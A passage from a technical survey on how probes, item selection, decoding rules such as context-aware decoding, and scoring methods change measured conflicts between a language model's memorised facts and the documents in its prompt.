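None of these experiments includes a document that contradicts the model. They measure recall, and answers can come only from the weights and the list. Jeripity Venkata nevertheless cites the paper in May 2026 as a warning that evaluation procedures can shift the observed balance between parametric and contextual knowledge. The citation names Weijia Shi as first author and gives a different title, "Retrieval-constrained decoding for faithful generation", but the preprint number belongs to the paper by El Hamdani and colleagues. El Hamdani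 and colleagues counted no contextual answers, so the claim about the balance is an inference from their work. It is plausible because a probe that changes which facts count as known also changes which items a conflict test includes.

### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

Other research gives stronger evidence that a model can know a fact and still answer wrongly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one. They define the model's knowledge of the fact, K, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

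The score can be external or internal. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier on separate questions to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. If the internal score gives a higher K than any external one, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

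One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" close to zero. Each of two correct answers was paired with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in only three pairs, while the internal classifier did so in all eight. A closed-book test with greedy decoding would have recorded that the model doesn't know who makes the bus.

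The full study covers about 1,700 questions on four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author) and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the reference answer if it was not among them. On average, the internal score gave a K 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

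In about 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which required that no sample be correct in any wording and that the reference answer have a probability below 0.01. A single wrongly marked answer can create or destroy a perfect ranking. K is less sensitive to such errors, and the gap in K appeared for all three models and all four relations.

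Knowledge of this kind is hard to use. Averaged over the models, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the answer that the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and this would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (October 2026) trace many such failures to the start of the answer. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, supplied the first token of the correct answer, and let the model continue with greedy decoding. This is equivalent to a prefix tree that allows one branch at the first step and any token after that. They tested 16 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on three sets of English trivia and search questions. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, so that the supplied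 token is never the whole answer.

Supplying just the first token corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of the errors, depending on the model. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected stayed between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 46.7% of its missed questions once it had the first token.

Like the retriever's list, the cue contains information. As Sok and colleagues point out, someone who hears that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city starting with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. They ran several controls to find out how much of the effect is guessing:

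- A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, and a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models. Starting the answer for the model does not help in itself.
- They paired questions of the same type, such as two that ask for a person, and gave each question its own correct first token and its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model had considered both tokens about equally likely. In four models, the continuation was more confident after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.
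- They let two Llama models reason step by step 16 times per question, with no cue. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors that this reasoning also solved at least once, but only 27% (8B) and 34% (70B) of the others.

The second control is the most convincing because both tokens narrow down the answer by a similar amount. It shows a real but modest preference for the correct start. The third supports the same conclusion but is less conclusive, because a model can guess correctly by luck in 16 attempts. The 27% and 34% are errors that the cue corrected, with no other sign that the model had stored the fact. Some of these corrections are probably guesses that the cue made easy.

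Neither study put a contradicting document in the prompt. Such a document would probably override a fact like the Volvo B58 one easily, since the model hardly ever writes that fact even without a contradiction. If a probe counted such facts as known, the conflict test would include items on which the model almost never gives the remembered answer. The model would then appear to rely heavily on the document, although it had trouble producing the fact even without one.

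### How selecting items changes the rate

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, first without a document. In one later test, each prompt repeated the model's closed-book answer ("You said ..."), stated a contrary answer, and asked the question again. The table splits the context-following rate by whether the closed-book answer had been correct, which shows how selecting questions on that basis can change the rate.

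| Model | Closed-book answer correct | Closed-book answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.6% of 221 items | 83.0% of 229 items |
| DeepSeek V3 | 77.5% of 178 | 82.0% of 272 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% of 234 | 95.4% of 216 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.2% of 208 | 97.9% of 242 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% of 279 | 98.3% of 171 |

Over all 450 items, Llama followed the document 70.0% of the time. A researcher who kept only the facts it had answered correctly would have reported 56.6%. Jeripity Venkata had expected the opposite, that models would keep their wrong answers more often than their right ones. The paper suggests that strong encoding in training explains both why the model gets a fact right and why it then follows the document less often.

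Of the five models, only Llama shows a statistically significant difference. When a model follows the document on nearly every item, as GPT-5.5 did here, the choice of items can't change the rate much. The effect of selection therefore depends on the model and on how strongly the test pushes it toward the document.

In a hypothetical example, a strict probe admits 400 items, and the model follows the document on 228 of them (57%). A more lenient probe admits the same 400 plus another 200 that the model knows less well, and the model follows the document on 160 of those (80%). The overall rate rises by almost eight points, to (228 + 160)/600 = 64.7%, although none of the model's answers have changed.

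When a looser probe accepts more answers, whether the context-following rate rises or falls depends on why the strict probe rejected the extra items. If the model knew them well and had only written "PSG" where the reference was "Paris Saint-Germain", it might follow the document on just 50% of them, and the rate would fall to 54.7%. The number of facts the looser probe adds doesn't show which way the rate will move.

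Selection also complicates comparisons between models. If each model is scored only on the questions it answered correctly, DeepSeek's rate in the table is based on 178 questions and GPT-5.5's on 279. GPT-5.5's additional questions are likely to include more obscure facts. Restricting the comparison to questions all the models answered correctly would remove this difference but leave a smaller and easier set.

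### One answer or many consistent ones

The split in that table is based on one closed-book answer per question. A single answer is easy to collect, but it can be a lucky guess, and the model might have answered differently if the question had been worded another way.

Sun and colleagues reduce this risk with a filter that keeps only facts on which the model is consistent across rewordings. They take questions that have two or more acceptable answers in their source data and ask the model, yes or no, whether each answer is correct. The model must also reject the competing answer, because language models tend to agree with whatever the user suggests. A model that agreed with both answers would look consistent on each separately but would fail the filter.

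The single-answer probe tests whether the model's answer matches the reference, while the filter tests whether the model has a stable preference among the competing answers, correct or not. Stability is arguably the better criterion for studying conflict, because a document can contradict a mistaken belief as well as a true one, and a probe that requires correctness excludes mistaken beliefs.

The filter removes many questions, and the number varies widely between models. From a pool of roughly 13,700, the filter and some later checks left 7,250 for GPT-5.2, 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B, 2,893 for Mistral-7B and only 177 for OLMo2-7B. These numbers are a poor guide to how much each model knows. Qwen2.5-14B kept 4,250, far fewer than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and this is more plausibly due to a difference in how the two respond to yes/no questions than to a difference in knowledge.

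Passing the filter also doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answer in another format. Sun and colleagues later gave each model a passage that supported its own belief, told it to rely on that belief, and asked it to explain its view and pick an option. GPT-5.2 chose the expected answer 89% of the time, but Mistral-7B did so only about 63% of the time, even though nothing in the prompts opposed the answer it had consistently endorsed. If the passage had contradicted that answer, a researcher could easily have attributed all of the remaining 37% to the conflict.

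Filtering for consistency doesn't remove every guess either. A model that guesses English whenever it is unsure of a country's official language will do so however the question is worded, and may also reject the alternatives. *Inside-Out* addresses this risk by choosing relations with a single correct answer that is hard to guess. Having a single answer also matters for conflict tests, because a document that names another of Messi's teams doesn't contradict a model that named Barcelona.

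### When the fact was never there

In a conflict study that reports rates over all its items, missing knowledge and reliance on the document both lower the rate of parametric answers. Let k be the share of facts that the model can recall, and r the share of those on which it sticks to its memory when a document contradicts it. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the rate of parametric answers over all items is

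parametric answers / all items = k × r

Suppose two models each answer from memory half the time when a document contradicts an answer they can recall, so that r = 0.5 for both. If one can recall 10% of the authors in a test and the other 60%, they will answer from memory on 5% and 30% of the whole test. The second rate is six times the first only because the second model can recall six times as many authors.

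In the 31-model study by Fouilhé and colleagues, from September 2026, parametric answers rose with model size more regularly for book authors than for capitals. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree perfectly, was 0.81 for authors and 0.48 for capitals. But larger models also recalled more when there was no conflict. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models recalled none of the authors, so k was zero and the rate had to be close to zero. Part of the trend for authors must therefore reflect what the larger models had learned, and only the rest can reflect how they handle a contradiction.

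The problem is much smaller for capitals, because every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall 85% or more of them. Differences between those models therefore come mostly from r. Fouilhé and colleagues accordingly treat capitals and official languages as cases of real competition between memory and context, but they attribute small models' near-zero rates for authors and company founders to missing knowledge.

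Here too, whether the knowledge is missing depends on how it is tested. The 0% for authors comes from letting the models write and searching the text for the right name. Fouilhé and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to two fixed candidates, the correct author and a wrong one that the prompt didn't mention. Every model scored at least 50% on every relation in this test, which the researchers take as a sign that the weights favour the correct answer. But guessing would also give 50%, so a score near that level is no evidence of knowledge. A score well above it would suggest that the model had stored something about the author that didn't appear in the text it wrote.

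Another weakness of the closed-book recall check is that it used unfinished statements such as "The capital of Poland is", whereas the standard conflict prompt was a question. A model might complete the statement correctly and still fail to answer the question, even with no false statement in the prompt. To rule that out, the recall check would have to use the conflict prompt with only the contradicting sentence removed.

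## Decoding methods built to favour one source

Contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the document and uses the difference to favour one source, whereas a mask forbids some outputs regardless of where an answer comes from. Most contrastive methods aim to make models follow retrieved text more closely. They also show how much the numbers of parametric and contextual answers can change while the weights stay fixed.

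### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD). At each step the software runs the model twice, once on the document and the question and once on the question alone, with the answer so far appended to both. This gives every token y two probabilities, p_with(y) and p_without(y). CAD then scores each token in proportion to

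p_with(y)^(1+α) / p_without(y)^α

and rescales the scores so that they add up to one. The same expression can be written as p_with(y) × (p_with(y)/p_without(y))^α, where the ratio is the factor by which the document made the token more likely. The number α sets how much that factor counts. At α = 0 it drops out and leaves ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for conflicts between document and memory.

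In an example with invented numbers, a document says that London is the capital of Poland. With the document in its context, the model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.60 and London 0.40. Without the document, it gives Warsaw 0.90 and London 0.02. Ordinary greedy decoding with the document returns Warsaw. CAD favours answers that the document makes more likely, and here the document makes London 20 times as likely and Warsaw a third less likely. At α = 0.5, London scores 0.40^1.5/0.02^0.5 = 1.79 and Warsaw scores 0.60^1.5/0.90^0.5 = 0.49, so London gets about 0.79 of their combined probability, rising to 0.95 at α = 1.

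The point at which the preference flips follows from the odds of London against Warsaw:

odds = (0.40/0.60) × 30^α

The 30 is London's factor of 20 divided by Warsaw's factor of 2/3. The odds are even when 30^α = 1.5, so α is about 0.12. At that value, the share of contextual answers under greedy decoding would jump from 0% to 100% over many such items.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on NQ-Swap, the entity-substitution set that Longpre and colleagues built from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages. They scored answers by exact match with the substituted name. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. Among the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, larger models gained more. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models rely more on memory.

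### The cost when document and memory agree

CAD raises the scores of tokens that the document made more likely, which may not include a fact the model already knew. Suppose the document correctly says that Warsaw is the capital and also mentions its region, Masovia. Warsaw's probability is 0.90 with or without the document, while Masovia's rises from 0.001 to 0.05. At α = 1, Warsaw scores 0.90 and Masovia scores 0.05²/0.001 = 2.5, so the model answers "Masovia". At α = 0.5, it would answer "Warsaw".

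In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man* and gave it a passage that read "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". The model answered "Rashida Jones" with ordinary sampling, but with context-aware decoding (CAD) it gave the character's name, "Zooey Rice".

CAD's effect on accuracy when the context is unaltered varies a good deal between studies. In the original experiments it helped most models on the unaltered NQ passages, and LLaMA-30B went from 23.8% to 34.0%. Newer models have mostly lost accuracy. In *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025), CAD raised Llama3-8B from 47.8% to 77.9% on NQ-Swap but lowered it from 85.7% to 40.2% on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions with supporting text. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues,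 2026) reports smaller changes for the same model, from 47.2% to 56.0% on NQ-Swap and from 88.6% to 55.8% on TriviaQA. The two papers' scores without CAD are close, so the difference between their CAD results presumably comes from how each team set up the method.

The November 2026 comparison by Lee, Park and Lim found a much smaller loss. Across six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, CAD gained 7.8 points on passages that contradict a known fact and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. On the ordinary passages, CAD corrected 15.0% of the answers that sampling had got wrong and turned 7.1% of the right ones wrong. Because sampling had got far more answers right than wrong, the losses outweighed the gains.

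Their paper also shows that the prompt "without the document" can be built in several ways. Removing the passage usually removes the instruction to use it as well, so CAD's second prompt differs from the first in two ways. When they kept the instruction but swapped in an unrelated passage, the gain was 5.8 points on contradicting passages, and the change of −0.3 on ordinary ones was not statistically significant. When they kept the passage but told the model to ignore it, the gain on contradicting passages was again 5.8 points, with no change on ordinary ones. Their own method contrasts the full prompt with both of these prompts, each at its own strength, and gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. The result therefore depends on the choice of second prompt as well as on α.

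### Setting the strength token by token

Later methods try to apply the contrast only where document and memory disagree. AdaCAD, a common baseline in these papers, replaces α at each step with a measure of how far the two sets of predictions diverge, so the contrast disappears when they are identical. Zhou and colleagues train a small classifier on the model's attention weights, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. Their method uses a contrastive rule when the classifier predicts a conflict and greedy decoding otherwise.

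COIECD, from Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, makes the decision for each token separately. It relies on the observation that in natural text the surprise of a token, −log p(y), tends to stay close to the entropy, which is the average surprise the model expects at that point. COIECD compares a token's surprise with the document to the entropy without it. A token inside a set band counts as compatible with the model's memory, and one outside it as a sign of conflict. With g(y) = log p_with(y) − log p_without(y), the scores are

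- inside the band: log p_without(y) + α g(y)
- outside the band: log p_with(y) + α g(y)

Yuan and colleagues set α to 1. The first line then reduces to log p_with(y), which is ordinary decoding, and the second becomes CAD with α = 1. At this setting, COIECD therefore applies CAD to some tokens and ordinary decoding to the rest.

On unaltered NQ questions, CAD lowered the exact-match score of FLAN-T5-3B from 46.0% to 38.9%, while COIECD raised it to 48.8%. But COIECD's caution makes it less accurate when passages contradict the model's memory. In tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, COIECD kept Llama3-8B at 83.1% on TriviaQA but reached only 51.2% on NQ-Swap, compared with 77.9% for CAD.

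CoCoA, the method that Khandelwal and colleagues propose, computes a weight λ between 0 and 1 at each step and scores tokens by

p_without(y)^(1−λ) × p_with(y)^λ

Three signals determine λ. The first is the Rényi divergence between the two sets of predictions, a distance that here gives extra weight to unlikely tokens. The second is the entropy gap, or how much more certain the model becomes when given the document. The third is the top token's lead over the runner-up when the document is present. On Llama3-8B, CoCoA scored 79.2% on NQ-Swap and 90.4% on TriviaQA, outperforming both ordinary decoding and CAD on each dataset.

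The published formula makes the first of those scores hard to explain. A blend of two predictions cannot favour London over Warsaw if both favour Warsaw, and even λ = 1 only gives ordinary decoding. The signs on the conflict signals also make λ fall as conflict grows, whereas the text describes it as rising. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public code instead fixes λ at 0.5 and adds a full contrast term, which amounts to CAD with α = 0.5. In that paper's tests, CoCoA and CAD with α = 0.5 score identically on Llama2-13B but differ widely on Qwen2.5-7B, so it is unclear which rule produced which CoCoA result.

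### A dial that turns both ways

CK-PLUG can push a model towards either source. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), which introduces it, has the software act only at steps where the document makes the model less certain, as measured by a rise in entropy. At those steps it scores the leading candidates by

β log p_without(y) + (1 − β) log(p_with(y)/p_without(y))

The paper calls this weight α, but it runs in the opposite direction to CAD's α, so this report calls it β. At β = 1 the score depends only on the model's memory, and at β = 0 it depends only on the change that the document made. At β = 0.5 the two p_without terms cancel and leave half of log p_with(y), which ranks tokens in the same order as ordinary decoding.

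The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on NQ questions whose passages contain a false answer.

| Setting | Contextual answers | Parametric answers | Parametric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 63.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary decoding | 43.9% | 34.1% | 43.5% |
| β = 0.5 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 42.1% |
| β = 1 | 22.5% | 57.6% | 71.9% |

As β changes, one model's parametric answers range from 7.3% to 57.6%, and its parametric share ranges from about 10% to 72%. (The paper's abstract gives 42.1% as the baseline, which is the figure for β = 0.5.) Under ordinary decoding, the four models in the paper had parametric shares between 31.3% and 55.9%. Changing β in one model therefore moved the share by about 62 points, two and a half times the gap between the highest and lowest of the four models.

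A response that contains both answers counts towards both totals, so the two percentages for Mistral-7B under ordinary decoding add up to 104.8%. The share can also look normal when the text has degraded. Removing the entropy check, so that the formula applied at every step, reduced the proportion of Llama-3-8B responses that contained either answer from 82.4% to 53.8% at β = 0.

The experiment shows that changing the decoding can produce very different balances between memory and context with the same weights, documents and questions. A model may still have its own leaning, since the balance under ordinary decoding differed between the four models.

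### When the document corrects, misleads or agrees

NQ-Swap always counts the document's answer as correct, so a decoding rule that always copied that answer would score 100%. The test would not show how the rule handles a document that is wrong.

In June 2026 Jiang and colleagues published TriState-Bench, which separates three situations. They collected 6,471 facts and asked each model three versions of a question about each fact, without a document. A fact counted as known if the model got all three right and as unknown if it got all three wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then built three sets of 400 items per model:

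- Correction: the model doesn't know the fact, and the document states it correctly.
- Resistance: the model knows the fact, and the document states a false answer of the same type.
- Agreement: the model knows the fact, and the document confirms it.

The true answer is the reference in all three. The table shows exact-match scores for Llama3-8B. The halfway blend multiplies the square roots of p_with and p_without. Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), the paper's own method, shifts the output towards the document when the model's top token is more probable with the document than without it, and back towards memory otherwise.

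| Decoding | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 2.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% |
| Halfway blend | 40.8% | 42.5% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary greedy | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| CAD, α = 1 | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| COIECD | 30.3% | 1.8% | 35.0% |
| CoCoA | 31.3% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

The resistance column measures whether a model rejects a false passage, which a test made only of swapped entities does not. In one item, the passage calls John Adams the first president of the United States. TriState-Bench marks the answer "John Adams" as wrong, but NQ-Swap would mark it as right. The same response to the same document can therefore raise the score on a swapped-entity test and lower it on a resistance test.

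Most of the failures in that column come from adding the false passage, not from the contrastive methods. Llama3-8B answers 91.5% of these questions correctly without a document but only 4.5% with the false passage under ordinary greedy decoding, and CAD removes most of the remaining correct answers. Across the four base models in the main comparison, greedy decoding scores between 1.0% and 5.3%.

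The low CAD scores in the other two columns have a different cause. CAD acts on every token, including the one that ends the answer, so it can turn a contextual answer into an "other" answer without changing which source the model favours. Llama3-8B's low scores do not show a return to memory, since it had not learned the correction facts. When asked which country has the most pyramids, it answers "Sudan" under a blend that leans partly on memory. With CAD at α = 1, it copies a whole sentence from the passage, beginning "Sudan has the most pyramids", which exact match rejects. Qwen2.5-7B stops too early, so that "Greenland shark" becomes "Greenland", and Mistral-7B sometimes produces rows of underscores.

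Only ARR among these methods recovers a substantial part of the resistance items, with 15.8% to 33.3% across the four base models. However, it uses the model's confidence to decide which source to trust, and a false passage can make a model confident. On the chat version of Llama2-13B, ARR gained 10.5 points on resistance but lost 17.8 on correction.

An average over the three states hides most of this. A rule that always gave the document's answer would score 100%, 0% and 100%, and a model that knew its facts and ignored every document would score 0%, 100% and 100%. Both average 67%. The measured averages on Llama3-8B are similarly close, at 61.7% for ARR and 61.5% for the same model with no document. Weighting the states equally is also a choice, and someone whose search tool seldom returns false documents would care mostly about the correction and agreement columns.

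### Changing the system or observing it

One could reasonably object that none of this concerns measurement, because measurement should test the original system, and CAD and CK-PLUG build a different one. In the first example, the model that has read the document still gives Warsaw a higher probability than London. CAD returns London by adding a second prompt that the user never sent, at a strength the researcher chose.

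For claims about the model alone, the objection is correct. Researchers often choose the strength by its results, which makes such claims weaker still. Lee, Park and Lim set α for each method by its gains on a set of development questions, and half of that score counted the document's false answer as right. This tuning makes sense for a product that should follow its documents, but the resulting context-following rate partly reflects what the tuning rewarded. The rate describes the model and the decoding rule together, so it is the right figure for someone who plans to deploy both.

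The same two runs can be used for measurement without generating text with CAD, since the flip point of 0.12 is computed from p_with and p_without alone. The flip point can also separate items that a greedy count treats alike. Two items may both count as parametric under ordinary decoding, yet one flips at 0.12 and the other only at 2, because the document barely changed the model's probabilities for the second. The flip point still depends on which second prompt supplies p_without, and for answers of several tokens it has to be computed over the whole answer.

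Setting α to 0 removes the second prompt, and with it the most serious part of the objection, but leaves a decoding rule in place. The usual rules are milder than CAD, COIECD and CK-PLUG in that they do not reverse which of two tokens is more probable. Lowering the temperature preserves the order of all tokens, and common truncation rules discard unlikely tokens and preserve the order of the rest. These settings can still change the answer as a whole by affecting its early tokens.

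One result suggests that CAD has a much larger effect than lowering the temperature. When Lee, Park and Lim lowered the temperature to 0.3, from recommended values of 0.6 or 0.7, the average word-overlap score against the substituted answers in NQ-Swap rose from 56.9 to 57.2. CAD raised it to 62.4. The result comes from one test with short answers, and temperature would have a larger effect on items where the answers from the two sources are almost equally probable.

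Defaults also differ between models. The same study sampled from Qwen3 at temperature 0.7, choosing among at most 20 candidate tokens, and from Llama-3.1 at temperature 0.6 with no such cap. It left Qwen3 out of its greedy comparison because the model's developer advises against greedy decoding. When defaults differ like this, researchers comparing models have to choose between giving each model its recommended settings, so that the rates describe the systems people use, and using one decoding rule for all of them.

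## Scoring fixed candidates, offering options or letting the model write

A researcher can compare the probabilities of two fixed answers, list the answers as lettered options, or let the model write freely. These methods can give different results for the same model and item. The first, candidate scoring, seems to avoid the choice of a decoding rule because the model writes nothing.

### Turning probabilities into an answer

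Suppose that an answer consists of n tokens, a₁ to aₙ, and that x is the prompt. Researchers commonly use three scores:

- first-token score = log p(a₁ | x)
- summed score = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | x, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)
- averaged score = summed score / n

Evaluations that score fixed candidates compute a score for the parametric answer (from memory) and the contextual answer, and count the higher-scoring one as the model's answer. Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly that answer. Every extra token lowers this sum, and averaging over the tokens compensates for that. Fouilhé and colleagues use the summed score for their 31 models. They use the first-token score only to trace how the preference develops from layer to layer.

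The scores can disagree, as the New York example from the discussion of masking shows. Boston is the parametric answer in that example, and the probabilities were 0.30 for "New", 0.20 for "York" after "New", and 0.10 for "Boston". Suppose also that "New" is the most likely first token and that "Jersey" follows it with probability 0.40.

| Reading | New York | Boston | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | log 0.30 = −1.20 | log 0.10 = −2.30 | Contextual |
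| Summed | log 0.06 = −2.81 | log 0.10 = −2.30 | Parametric |
| Averaged | −2.81 / 2 = −1.41 | −2.30 | Contextual |
| Greedy free text | not written | not written | Other ("New Jersey") |

The first-token score for New York includes all the probability of New Jersey and New Orleans, because all three begin with the same token. Answers that share a first token therefore get the same score.

The averaged score is biased towards names whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones, as a surname often is from a forename. If the first of four tokens has probability 0.01 and the other three are certain, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.32 per token. This is higher than the score of a one-token answer with probability 0.30, which the model is 30 times as likely to write. The summed score doesn't have this problem, but it covers only one wording, so a model that would usually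 write "New York City" or a full sentence gets a low score for the bare name.

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, also describe a prior-corrected score, which divides an answer's probability by its probability under a second prompt without the context and the question. This keeps answers from ranking first just because they are common phrases. But if a researcher running a conflict test removes only the document from the second prompt and keeps the question, the correction divides out the model's memory of the fact, which is one of the two things the test is meant to compare. The score is then the same ratio that context-aware decoding uses to favour the document.

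In the option-letter format, the prompt lists the answers under labels such as A and B, and the researcher either compares the labels' probabilities or lets the model write a label. Answer length no longer matters because each label is normally a single token.

Every candidate-scoring method selects one of the listed answers, even if the model would almost never write any of them, but these methods can show how strong a preference is. Paraselli and colleagues use the margin log P(parametric answer) − log P(contextual answer), which is zero when the two are equally likely. They note that the margin can also change when the model shifts towards unrelated outputs, but found little of this in their experiments. Free text can contain a third answer, a refusal or both answers with an explanation, but someone then has to classify it.

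Tsvilodub and colleagues compared these methods on questions about irony, deceit, humour and other non-literal language, using four models from 2022 and 2023. Comparing option labels gave the highest accuracy for three of the models, while free text was slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For an older GPT model, the ranking of the methods changed with the kind of language tested. The questions didn't involve conflicts with memory, but the study shows how much a researcher's choice of method can affect the results.

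### Two readings of the same conflicts

Fouilhé and colleagues directly compare two ways of scoring answers to context-memory conflicts. In one, they let each model write up to ten tokens and searched the text for either city. In the other, they compared the summed scores of the two cities. Across the 31 models, the parametric rates from the two methods correlate at about 0.98 and the contextual rates at about 0.73. The contextual correlation is lower mainly because free text sometimes contains a third answer, while candidate scoring has to choose one of the two cities.

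Suppose two models each give 40% parametric answers under both methods. Candidate scoring gives both a contextual rate of 60%. In free text, the first model writes a third answer 10% of the time and the second 40%, so their contextual rates are 50% and 20%. The correlation for contextual answers fell further when the researchers put unrelated text between the false statement and the question, because third answers became more common.

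A correlation of 0.98 means that models with a high rate under one method tend to have a high rate under the other, but the rates themselves can differ. If candidate scoring doubled every model's parametric rate, the correlation would be 1.

The paper's tables show such differences for the seven Pythia models on the standard question about capitals. The candidate rates below are 100% minus the published contextual rates, and the free-text rates are averages over the paper's ten country groups.

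| Pythia model | Parametric, candidate scoring | Parametric, free text |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 4% | 3% |
| 410M | 11% | 10% |
| 1B | 16% | 15% |
| 1.4B | 53% | 39% |
| 2.8B | 71% | 64% |
| 6.9B | 46% | 34% |
| 12B | 49% | 44% |

These two columns also correlate at about 0.98, but they differ by up to 14 points. The order of the models also changes, since the 1.4B model relies on memory more than the 12B model under candidate scoring but less in free text. The candidate rates come from 2,000 prompts and the free-text rates from all 47,299. If the 2,000 are a random sample, though, sampling error would be only about two points either way.

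Candidate scoring gives the higher parametric rate in every row. We would expect this if some of the responses with a third answer came from items where the model gave the memorized city more probability than the city in the prompt. The correlation is good evidence that either method can roughly sort these models by their reliance on memory, but it doesn't justify comparing a rate from a paper that scored candidates with a rate from one that let the model write.

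### When the readings come apart

The gap can be far larger. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied facts that have changed, such as who coaches a football club. A model may have learned both the earlier and the later holder of a post. Both answers come from memory, with no document involved, so the results don't measure whether a model relies on memory or context. They show how much the results of two ways of testing the same model can differ.

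Hossain and colleagues tested four base models, which have had no training in following instructions, on 8,746 handovers from Wikidata. They compared the averaged scores of the older and newer names, and selected cases in which the older name scored higher after a plain question but the newer name scored higher after a question beginning "As of" and a date. They then tried a second cue, putting "In" and the year before the plain question. After this cue, they also let the models write an answer of up to 25 tokens.

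| Model | Newer name scores higher | Model writes newer name | Model writes older name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% of 101 | 6% of 32 | 9% of 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78% of 248 | 15% of 39 | 26% of 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 79% of 481 | 15% of 71 | 11% of 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% of 596 | 1% of 87 | 2% of 87 |

When candidates are scored, the newer fact ranks ahead in 61% to 81% of cases, while the models write it in 1% to 15%. The paper presents these figures side by side, although the candidate figures cover all the selected cases and the free-text figures cover only a part held back for testing.

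The two sets also seem to be selected differently. The candidate figures include only cases that passed a recall filter, which required the newer name to have an averaged score of at least −3 with the first date cue. The held-back cases come from a larger pool. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, that pool has 209 cases and the first column has 101, so more than half of the pool apparently failed the filter. Some of this model's gap may therefore come from harder cases in the held-back set.

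For Llama, the pool has 642 cases compared with 596, a difference of 46. Even if all 46 were among the 87 held-back cases, 41 filtered cases would remain, and the model wrote the newer name at most once among them, so the different denominators can't explain a fall from 81% to 1%.

Third answers explain much of the difference, but not all of it. With the date cue, 79% of Llama's responses continued the question without naming anyone, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President". Across the four models, the percentages work out to about 20 responses with the newer name and 23 with the older one. So when the models did name one of the two people, they did not show the preference for the newer one that candidate scoring suggests.

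The recall filter is also more lenient than it looks. An average score of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5% per token, or roughly one in 8,000 for a three-token name. A fact can therefore pass the filter even though the model would hardly ever write it.

The two methods also disagree in the other direction. The researchers selected these cases so that the newer name never scores higher after the plain question, but Qwen-2.5-7B still wrote it in 21% of its 39 held-back cases. One possible reason is that candidate scoring places the name directly after the question, whereas a model that writes freely often begins by repeating the question, as in "The head coach of FC Shakhtar Donetsk is". The probabilities of the two names may be quite different after that opening.

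Hossain and colleagues keep candidate scoring as their main measure because base models so often fail to name anyone. This is a reasonable way to find out which of two names the model's weights make more likely, but it would be a poor estimate of how often a user gets the newer name. The better agreement on capitals is probably partly due to the prompt used there, which ends in "A:" and mentions one of the two cities, making a city the natural next word.

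### What a list of options adds

Scoring candidates can leave the prompt unchanged, but listing options changes it. If the options are Warsaw and London, the model only has to recognize Warsaw rather than recall it. This matters most for facts that a model has stored but rarely writes, like the maker of the Volvo B58. As with masking, the model can name a third city or refuse only if one of the options allows it.

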